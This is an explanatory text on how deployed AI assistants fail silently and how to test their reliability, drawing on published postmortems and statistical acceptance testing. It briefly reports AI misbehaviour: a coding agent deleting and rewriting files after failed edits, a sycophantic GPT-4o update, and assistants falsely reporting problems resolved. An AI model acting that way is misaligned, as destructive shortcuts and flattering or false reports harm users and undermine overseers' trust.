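Suppose a customer on a monthly plan asks the telephone company's assistant whether she can have a late fee refunded. The policy allows refund requests within 14 days of the bill, and it has been 20 days, so the correct answer is no. For each stage in handling her question, the table lists one fault that somebody would notice and one that would probably go unnoticed.

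| Stage | Task | Visible fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Choose a server and a model | No server accepts the request | A weaker model than the company chose answers it |
| Retrieval | Find the policy page | The search times out | The search returns the May policy, with its 30-day limit |
| Prompt assembly | Combine the question, the page, the conversation so far and the company's instructions | The prompt is too long and the server rejects it | The software cuts off the sentence with the 14-day limit |
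| Model | Generate the reply | The server runs out of memory | A fault in word selection turns "cannot" into "can" |
| Filters | Block replies that disclose private data | The filter blocks every reply | The filter stops running and lets another customer's address through |
| Tools | Read the account or issue a refund | The billing system refuses the connection | The tool issues a refund, loses the confirmation and issues it again |
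| Delivery | Send the reply to the customer | The page shows an error | The last sentence, which contains an exception, goes missing |

Real services don't always keep to this order. An agent may call a tool, read the result and return to the model several times before it replies. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that an agent may already have acted by the time a filter checks its output. For example, blocking the message "I have refunded your fee" does not reverse the refund.

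Prompt assembly often causes trouble in long conversations. When a session in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, nearly fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report on behalf of the Codex team, states that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. The team also found a risky use of tools. When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, so an interruption between the two steps could leave the user with neither version.

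Evidence of silent routing faults is harder to get, because customers rarely see which model answered them. One customer posted a request record on OpenAI's user forum, in the thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026). It showed that the service had passed a request for GPT-5.6 Thinking to GPT-5.5-mini without notice. One customer's log cannot establish what caused the fault or how many other customers it affected.

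Faults can also start well below the software in the table. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, sort them into 11 layers, from hardware and power supply up to agents, and describe how a fault in one layer spreads to others. For example, a memory error in a processor can silently corrupt a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and cause systematic errors. The framework is a useful checklist, but it doesn't measure how often these faults occur or spread.

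### Visible and silent failures

An outage is visible because the customer sees an error message and the operator's error count rises. In a silent failure, the service gives wrong answers on time and in good English, so the usual measurements of speed, errors and availability stay normal. For example, if the search index returns the May policy for five days, the assistant's availability for those days is still 100%, but every monthly customer who asks about a refund between day 15 and day 30 gets the wrong answer.

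Some failures are visible but misleading. On 2 June, a component used to enforce limits on Codex stopped working properly, and the service rejected requests with the error code for too many requests (OpenAI, 2026). A developer who believed the error code would have looked for the fault in their own program.

Silent faults can also occur without changing a model's answers. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, OpenAI mistakenly undercounted most users' use of two new models for about a week. After OpenAI corrected the count, users reached their usage limits 40% faster with one model and 25% faster with the other.

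Designers can make some silent failures visible. The billing service could compare the date on the retrieved page with the date in the company's policy register, and refuse to quote a deadline if they differ. It would then also have to refuse whenever the register was unavailable. Refusing is usually better than quoting a wrong deadline, because a customer who gets a wrong answer has no reason to ask a person.

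### How small failure rates add up

If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% each, that probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one run in five contains a failure.

The same multiplication applies when a request needs several services one after another. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 9 hours. Four such services are all available 0.999⁴ of the time, or about 99.6%, so requests that need all four fail for about 35 hours a year.

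Failures are seldom independent, but assuming that they are gives close to the lowest possible success rate for a chain. If no two steps ever failed in the same run, 80% of the 20-step runs would succeed. If all the steps always failed together because of one broken component, 99% would succeed. Likewise, four services that always failed together would be down for 9 hours a year instead of 35.

Shared causes of failure do the most harm when a company relies on a backup. Two independent copies of a service, each down for 9 hours a year, would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each copy's downtime came from something that stops both, such as a shared login system, they would be down together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times as long.

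OpenAI (2026) describes a shared cause of failure outside the company. On 23 July, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than its operators intended. This disrupted ChatGPT, Codex, the API (which other companies' software uses to access the models), file search and image moderation, so retrieval and filters could fail together. OpenAI moved traffic away from the affected region, but the provider's automatic protection against network attacks then dropped traffic in other regions. Some users had intermittent errors over nearly seven hours.

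Recovery can improve these figures. If the software detects each failed step and repeats it once, and the second attempt is independent, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and 99.8% of 20-step runs succeed. If the software detects only half the failures, about 90% of runs succeed. Repeating a search doesn't help if the index contains the wrong page.

Retrying failed requests also adds load. If clients try up to three more times after each failure, a complete outage multiplies their traffic by four. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration change on 3 February stopped many people from logging in, and that their software's retries put extra load on the systems behind the login page. Most regions recovered in under an hour, but one took almost three hours.

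A safeguard can itself cause a fault. OpenAI (2026) traced half an hour of errors on 4 March to events involving a circuit breaker, a mechanism that halts an operation to prevent further damage. The circuit breaker had paused some changes to how computing capacity was allocated, but other software kept queuing new changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service.

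Repair time matters as much as the number of faults. A service that fails once every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair is down for about 9 hours a year. If engineers cut the repair time to 15 minutes, the service is down for about 2 hours a year. A system that needs four such services to all be working is down for about 9.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this entirely to three faults in the company's infrastructure.

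On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

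These shares understate how many people the fault affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation probably followed it. Some users were therefore affected much more than the average user.

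Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. From 25 August the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change to the setting.

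The remaining fault also concerned the choice of tokens on TPUs. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so rounding could lead them to rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove this mismatch, and took out the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

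But the workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

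Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the loss of quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

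A benchmark could miss the routing fault in its early weeks. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 questions. If the service misroutes 0.8% of the questions and the model gets all of those wrong, the expected score falls to 89.3%. That 0.7-point drop is smaller than the score's standard error of about 0.95 points. A benchmark that sent its questions straight to a correctly configured server would show no drop, however many questions it had. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where test questions are routed the same way as customer requests.

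### How other customers' requests can change an answer

The postmortem states that Anthropic never lowers model quality because of demand, but server load can still change an answer unintentionally. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains how this happens even at a temperature of zero.

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model adds many numbers for each token. The fastest way to divide this work within a chip depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The same question can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are almost tied,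 the difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the reply.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

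The experiment used one prompt and checked whether the replies matched, not whether they were right. Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so these differences may often be harmless. They matter more if the billing assistant's model gives yes and no almost equal probability.

The fix also makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, the ordinary software finished 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the best version with a fixed order took 42. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making it faster, so further work might reduce that time. If an operator used the slower software only for testing, where identical replies make faults easier to find, it would be testing different software from what its customers use.

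### Claude Code's faults in 2026

The 2025 faults were in the serving stack. When users complained again the following spring, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in the products built around the models. The API was unaffected, so a developer testing the same models through it would not have seen these problems.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, from high to medium. It did so because long waits had made the program seem frozen, and internal tests showed only slightly worse results at the lower setting. Users objected to the change, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. Everything worked as designed, so whether this counts as a failure depends on how much quality users would give up for speed, which Anthropic had misjudged.

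A change on 26 March introduced a fault in how Claude Code assembled prompts. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Developers wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn of that session. The model kept working with less and less of this record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

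This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trial use by staff. It appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards they asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew this code was faulty, so the test didn't measure how often such a review would raise false alarms.

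On 16 April developers added an instruction to keep replies short, with a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

### Testing a service before customers use it

The telephone company could use the following tests and pass criteria for its billing assistant. The thresholds are examples, and the company would set its own based on how serious a wrong answer would be and what failure rate it could accept.

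| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Load test | At twice the traffic of the busiest hour, 99% of replies arrive within 10 seconds, and accuracy on 500 known questions stays within 2 points of its level at quiet times |
| Fault injection | With the policy search switched off or returning the May page, the assistant quotes no deadline and offers a member of staff. No customer gets the same refund twice |
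| Replay after an update | The prompts for 1,000 recorded questions change only where developers intended, and no more right answers turn wrong than when the old version runs twice |
| Unseen run beside the old version | Over a full billing month, staff check the cases where the versions disagree and find the new one right at least as often. It changes no customer's account |
| Limited release | Over two weeks with 5% of customers, wrong answers, complaints and transfers to staff stay within limits that the company set beforehand |
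| Drift monitoring | After a tester puts the May page back into a test copy of the index, an alert reaches the engineer on duty within 15 minutes |
| Rehearsed rollback | The previous version handles all traffic within 10 minutes, and the next automatic deployment does not bring the withdrawn version back |
| Manual fallback | With the assistant off for the two busiest hours, every customer whose deadline falls that day reaches a person or gets a dated receipt that protects the claim |

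A load test sends more and more requests, usually from a program that simulates customers, until replies slow down or fail. It shows which component runs out of capacity first and how that affects the others. Testers often record only speed and errors, but the batching experiment and Claude's token-selection fault are good reasons to also score the answers at several levels of load. The simulated customers should retry after an error, as real software does, and the test should continue after the peak has passed. Otherwise it will miss the kind of slow recovery that followed OpenAI's February outage.

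In fault injection, testers cut a component's connection, delay its replies or make it return wrong data. Wrong data is the most useful for finding silent failures, because a service that handles a dead search index well may still answer from an outdated one. To look for shared causes of failure, testers can switch off something that several components use, such as the login system. They should then switch it back on while traffic is running, since the damage on 4 March came when operations resumed.

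Tools need a special version of this test. With a billing system, for example, the tester lets a refund go through but blocks the confirmation, so the assistant treats the refund as failed and requests it again. If each refund has a unique request number, the billing system can recognise the second request and reject it. But fault injection can only find faults that testers think of, and few would have thought to remove a workaround from the previous year.

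A replay sends recorded requests through the service again after an update. Comparing the prompts that the service assembles is more precise than comparing the answers, because assembly usually involves no randomness. Tibo's colleagues compared the exact tokens that versions of OpenAI's software from several months had sent to the model. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools and concluded that these did not affect performance. Answers need a looser comparison, because some will change even without an update unless the server fixes the order of its calculations. The tester therefore has to run the old version twice to get a baseline.

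Replays also don't reproduce timing or conversation well. A tester who plays back a two-hour session in two minutes leaves out the pause that set off Claude Code's memory fault. A customer's recorded messages can't change in response to what the assistant says. If the updated assistant asks which plan she has, her next recorded message will answer some other question.

### Testing with live traffic

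In what is often called shadow running, engineers run a new version beside the old one and give both the same live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. This tests the new version on the questions people are asking now, including those nobody thought to record, without its bad replies reaching customers. The new version must not be able to change accounts, or it will issue a second refund for each one the old version issues. The method uses nearly twice as much computing and, like a replay, gives a clean comparison only for the first message of a conversation. It also can't show how customers would react to the new replies.

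In a limited release, or canary release, a company gives the new version to a small share of customers and compares their results with those of other customers over the same days. This can reveal faults that exist only in the real service. OpenAI's faulty change in February, for example, had passed in staging, a copy of the service used for testing, but failed in production. Each customer should stay on one version, and the company should compare results separately for each type of device, plan and server, because a fault on one kind of server may not show up in the overall average.

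Small releases are poor at catching rare silent faults. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, a release to 5% of them covers 1,000, and a fault that spoils 0.8% of those will affect about eight. Reviewers who read 50 of the 1,000 at random have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the eight. A limited release also tests only the change being released. Claude's routing fault grew because of a later change that engineers regarded as routine, so changes to load balancing, settings and instructions need gradual release too. In 2026 Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make its models' answers worse.

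After release, operators monitor the data, questions and answers for changes, called drift. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel discussion, names embedding drift among the problems that can lead to significant errors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and many search indexes find pages by comparing these lists. If an operator changes the embedding program for new questions but not for the stored pages, the search still returns results, but they may be less relevant.

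As its simplest monitor, the company can send a question with a known answer through the whole service every few minutes. The question has to have different answers under the old and current policies, such as "Can I get a refund on day 20?" The company needs to update the expected answer whenever it changes the policy.

Users noticed the Claude faults before monitoring detected them. Similarly, the Codex team began its 2025 investigation because of public complaints, even though its own use and main product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a problem. The team improved its fault-reporting tool so that engineers could trace a bad session to the exact hardware that ran it. It also tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them.

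The telephone company can't rely on complaints as much, because a customer who is wrongly told she can have a refund may not find out for weeks, whereas programmers notice when an agent forgets what it was doing. The company would have to check a sample of ordinary conversations, including those that ended with a satisfied customer.

### Rollback and manual fallback

A rollback replaces a faulty version with the previous one. Rehearsals matter because the rollback system can have faults too. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration update on 25 July stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, which caused login failures and other errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Engineers withdrew the update within about 51 minutes and blocked it, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. About an hour and a half later, an automatic deployment reinstalled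 the update, causing a second disruption that lasted 34 minutes. A rehearsal would have missed this bug if it had ended as soon as the old version was running.

Somebody also has to decide to roll back, which is easy in an outage but harder when the service works but behaves badly. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts how the company released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The telephone company could shorten such a delay by agreeing in advance which results require a rollback and who may order one at night.

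Rolling back the assistant's software must not also roll back its data. If the company's backup contains both the program and its search index, restoring last month's version also brings back last month's refund policy. The rehearsal should therefore end with the question about day 20.

When no working version of the assistant is available, people have to take over. If the assistant handles 600 conversations an hour and an employee can handle six, replacing it fully would take 100 employees, which few companies keep in reserve. A realistic plan is to handle urgent cases first, such as customers whose refund deadline is that day, and take the other customers' details to call them later. The staff also need a separate way to look up the policy, because if they use the same search index as the assistant, the outdated page will mislead them too.

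## How can tests show how often a system will fail in use?

A test can show how often a system will fail in use if its cases match what users bring to the system, in roughly the same proportions. Testers who reword a prompt until the answer changes, or switch off a database to see what the assistant does, are looking for faults that developers can fix. They pick the cases most likely to go wrong, so the share that fails doesn't show how often customers will get a wrong answer.

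### Looking for faults and estimating failures

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which searches for faults, from operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in actual use and watches for failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, prefers to call operational testing "acceptance testing", because people use the result to decide whether to accept the system. Pan and colleagues did debug testing when they ran an attacker program on medical exam questions, and Zhao considers benchmarks of difficult, hand-picked questions close to debug testing too.

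The classic evidence for the distinction is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults he observed each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. This illustrative calculation shows why a long list of repaired faults is poor evidence of reliability.

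Faults this rare show up because many customers run the same software. Across 5,000 installations, a 5,000-year fault causes about one failure a year. To calculate these rates, Adams needed to know how much customers used each product, which most collections of fault reports omit. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020), a post to a mailing list on system safety, explains that Adams had the usage figures because IBM charged by machine usage.

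Frankl and colleagues judge a testing method by how reliable the program is after developers have fixed the failures that the tests revealed. By that measure, the method that finds failures more often can be the worse one. Suppose a program fails on two kinds of input, one making up 1% of use and the other 0.01%. Debug testing, in which the tester guesses where failures are likely, always finds the rare kind but finds the common kind only one time in five, so it leaves an expected failure rate of 0.8%. A hundred tests drawn at random from actual use find the common kind 63% of the time and leave an expected failure rate of about 0.38%, even though more than a third of such sets of tests find no failures. If the debug tester had guessed correctly where the common failure was, debug testing would have left a much lower failure rate than random testing. Frankl and colleagues found cases that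 favour each method, and neither was better in general.

They also avoid counting faults. Two teams repairing the same program may make different changes and so report different numbers of faults. The count is even less meaningful for a language model, because a wrong answer seldom traces back to one line that somebody could correct.

### The failure-probability formula

Ordinary software usually gives the same result from the same input and state, but its failures can still be described with probabilities. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives two reasons: nobody knows which inputs will make the program fail or which inputs will come next. A language model adds a third source of uncertainty, the random choice of words.

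Zhao takes his basic formula from safety engineering, where it gives the probability that a protective system fails dangerously when something calls on it:

F = Σₓ P(x) O(x, f(x)).

Here P(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, f(x) is the system's response, and O is the oracle's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes a fixed response to each demand and an oracle that makes no mistakes. For a language model, the tester can replace the verdict with r(x), the share of responses to demand x that fail across customers' wordings and repeated runs. This is one minus the demand's local probabilistic robustness. Then

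F = Σₓ P(x) r(x).

Suppose 70% of the telephone company's billing conversations are about balances, 25% about fee refunds and 5% about contract changes. If the assistant fails in 0.5% of the balance conversations, 4% of the refund conversations and 10% of the contract conversations, the overall failure probability is 0.35% + 1% + 0.5%, or 1.85%. Contract changes go wrong most often, but halving the failures on refunds would help twice as many customers as halving those on contract changes.

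The oracle may consist of fixed rules, a human reviewer or a second language model, and someone has to decide beforehand what it should count as a failure. In Zhao's example of a billing-support service, a serious failure means giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information, or falsely reporting that the service has resolved the problem. One demand is a whole conversation, which ends when the customer gets an answer, is transferred to staff or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. The company also has to decide whether a transfer to staff counts as a success, because if it does, an assistant that transfers every customer has a failure rate of zero.

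Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and others of several model families, in which instruction-trained models were correct more often but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of these errors, particularly on hard questions.

### How the mix of tasks changes the result

Two groups of people can get very different reliability from the same model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, using a method called HIP-LLM. They define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. They tested four models, now superseded, and included two tests of reading comprehension. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short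 passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level.

GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. If 80% of a user's tasks resemble BoolQ and 20% resemble RACE-H, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2%, or 83.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, so its expected success rate depends much less on the mix of tasks.

| Mix of tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
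|---|---|---|
| 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | 62.3% | 85.2% |

The gap widens when a user needs several right answers in a row. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o would complete five without a failure 41% of the time under the upper mix and 9% of the time under the lower one.

These mixes are illustrative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave RACE-H weights of 10%, 51.7% and 90%, which they did not measure from anyone's use either. GPT-4o's 55.2% is doubtful because they rank it above GPT-4o-mini on RACE-H in their text, but their table gives GPT-4o-mini 82.0%. The arithmetic holds for any model with scores this uneven, but the 55.2% is weak evidence that GPT-4o's scores were.

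### How many tests a claim needs

Zhao's hypothetical claim covers one version of the billing-support service and one population of customers. The company accepts the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. A service that seriously fails in 2.5% or more of conversations should therefore have at most a 5% chance of passing. Zhao stresses that 2.5% is not a recommended threshold. At that rate, a company with 20,000 conversations a month would have about 500 serious failures a month.

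The smallest possible test is one with no failures. If the true failure probability is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the bound U to be below 2.5%, the number of conversations n must exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.975, which is 118.3. The company therefore needs 119 conversations, all without a serious failure.

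One failure among the 119 raises the bound to 3.9%, so the service does not pass. A company that wants to allow for one failure has to plan a longer test from the start. The number n must then satisfy

(0.975)ⁿ + n (0.025)(0.975)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

where the left side is the chance of seeing no failure or one failure at a true rate of 2.5%. The smallest such n is 188.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a service with a true rate of 1% passes |
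|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
| 5 | 418 | 76% |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of a small test. A service that fails in only 1% of conversations is well within the requirement, but if the company ran 119 tests and tolerated no failures, it would reject that service seven times out of ten. Rejection therefore does not prove that a service is bad. Zhao makes the same point with an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. This evidence doesn't support acceptance, although the true rate may well be under 2.5%.

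The company also has to choose its plan before seeing the results. Suppose it runs 119 conversations, finds one failure, and then extends the test to 188, hoping to find no more. A service with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass under this two-stage rule 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data, but they use stricter limits at each look.

The number of failure-free tests needed to demonstrate a low failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Littlewood describes the case of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, whose software protection system originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. After concerns about whether that level could be demonstrated, an analysis of the whole reactor showed that once in 1,000 would be enough. By the formula above, this cut the number of failure-free tests needed from about 30,000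 to about 3,000. Flight-critical aircraft software may fail no more than once in a billion hours, which by the same reasoning would take about 340,000 years of failure-free running to demonstrate. A company that needs a very low rate of wrong refunds would do better to have staff confirm each large refund than to try to prove that the assistant almost never makes a wrong one.

### When the same customers come back

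Conversations with the same customer are rarely independent. If the assistant misreads a customer's contract in January, it will probably misread it again in February. Faults in the service can also link outcomes, as Claude's "sticky" routing did.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. When each customer supplies m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer, the design effect is

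D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five conversations per customer and a correlation of 0.2, D is 1.8. The company then needs about 215 failure-free conversations (119 × 1.8) from 43 customers. If every customer's five conversations always succeeded or failed together, D would be 5. The company would then need 595 failure-free conversations from 119 customers, because four out of every five conversations would add no information.

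This correction is approximate, especially when a test finds no failures. The company also can't estimate ρ from such a test, so it has to take the value from older data or assume a cautious one. Testing only one conversation per customer avoids the problem of repeated customers, but it gives too little weight to people who contact the company often, and they may have harder problems.

Some outcomes are still linked, however the company chooses customers. If it runs all its tests on one afternoon, they share the same copy of the search index, and a stale page that arrives the next morning can affect everyone. Zhao therefore wants testers to record shared incidents, retrieval conditions and servers with each result. He lists several statistical models for dependent outcomes but doesn't recommend any one of them for every case.

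### When the judge is wrong

A company that tests thousands of conversations will probably use a language model as the oracle. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of acceptable conversations that it flags by mistake. If R is the true failure rate, the rate that the judge reports is

R_J = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R).

Suppose the judge catches 80% of serious failures and raises no false alarms. If the true failure rate is 2.5%, the judge will flag only 2% of conversations on average, so the company needs a run of 149 clean verdicts instead of 119. False alarms raise the measured failure rate. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of good conversations, a service that never fails will have a measured failure rate of 3% on average.

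The errors can cancel out, but only at one failure rate. A judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% gives the correct failure rate on average when the true rate is about 4.8%. It turns a true rate of 1% into 1.8% and a true rate of 10% into 8.9%, which makes a good service and a bad one look more alike than they are. Marking more conversations does not reduce this distortion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same distortion occurs when a judge picks the better of two answers.

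The usual remedy is to have people label a smaller set of conversations, called a calibration set, and estimate the judge's error rates from it. The corrected failure rate is then (R_J − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). But the error rates are themselves estimates, so the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

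Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a rule for accepting or rejecting a system. They convert the required failure rate α into the rate that the judge would report, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α, and subtract a safety margin. At the 5% level, the system passes if the judge's reported rate is below

c = α′ − 1.645 √[α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀],

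where n_J is the number of conversations that only the judge marked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of real failures and acceptable conversations in the calibration set.

The margin can be large. Suppose the billing company has a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% mark 10,000 conversations, while staff mark another 1,000 for calibration and find 25 serious failures. With α at 2.5%, α′ is 2.98% and c is 2.31%. This value of c corresponds to a true failure rate of about 1.7%, so a service's true rate has to be well below 2.5% for it to have a good chance of passing. More than four fifths of the variance in the margin comes from the calibration set, so having the judge mark another 10,000 conversations would barely reduce the margin.

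If the company ignored the judge and used only the 1,000 conversations that staff had marked, the same kind of approximation would give a limit of about 1.7%, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts would not have lowered it. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that an imperfect judge beats direct human marking only when it is accurate enough. Their main illustration uses a required failure rate of 25%, at which 100 human labels contain about as many failures as 1,000 do at 2.5%. Judges are therefore least helpful for the rare, serious failures that companies most want to rule out.

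Staff can remove the false alarms by rechecking every conversation that the judge flags. To find the failures the judge missed, they also need to check a random sample of the conversations it passed.

### When the profile is wrong or the service changes

A test can misestimate how often a system will fail in use if its mix of questions differs from the mix users ask. In the earlier example, the billing assistant failed in 1.85% of conversations. Suppose a price rise changes the mix to 40% questions about balances, 50% about fee refunds and 10% about contract changes. The overall failure rate rises to 3.2%, even though the model, the documents and the failure rate for each type of question stay the same. A larger test with the old mix would only narrow the interval around 1.85%.

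The company can get the frequencies of common demands from its records, but it may need to deliberately collect examples of rare, serious ones. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when a frequency is uncertain. For example, if fee refunds make up between 25% and 50% of conversations, the company can calculate the failure rate at both percentages and use the higher one.

Tests need not follow the profile exactly if the tester knows how far they depart from it. A tester might run 200 conversations on each of the three topics, to learn more about the failure-prone ones, and then weight each topic's failure rate by its share of actual use. Testers can sometimes use results from debug tests in the same way. But weighting cannot correct for a type of demand that the tester left out.

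A reliability claim also applies to only one version of the service. For Zhao, the version includes the model's weights, the operator's instructions, the settings for choosing words, the search system, the filters, the caches and the routing. The claim should include a review date and list the changes that would invalidate it sooner. Even if the service doesn't change, a new group of customers can invalidate the profile, and a new judge can invalidate the measurements. Drift monitoring can detect these changes, but it doesn't measure the new failure rate.

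Repairs also change the system. Suppose the assistant fails in the 80th test conversation and developers fix the fault. The 79 successes came from the old version, so the company cannot simply add 40 from the new version to reach 119. Littlewood notes that attempts to fix a fault commonly introduce new ones. Statisticians can carry some evidence from one version to the next, but they need an argument that the new version is no worse.

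### Should each group of users have its own estimate?

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a service together with a specified population of users. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) made part of this argument in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, observing that an office program's reliability varies with how often people use each of its functions. The argument is stronger for language models because their users also differ in how they word the same request, in the history they bring to a conversation, and in what they accept as a good answer.

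An average failure rate can hide a serious problem for a minority of customers. Suppose 90% of the company's customers have monthly plans, with a failure rate of 1%, and the other 10% have annual contracts, with a failure rate of 9%. The overall rate is 1.8%, so the service could pass a large enough test with a limit of 2.5%, even though about one in eleven conversations with annual customers ends in a serious failure. A benchmark score would be even less likely to reveal the problem, since it isn't tied to either group.

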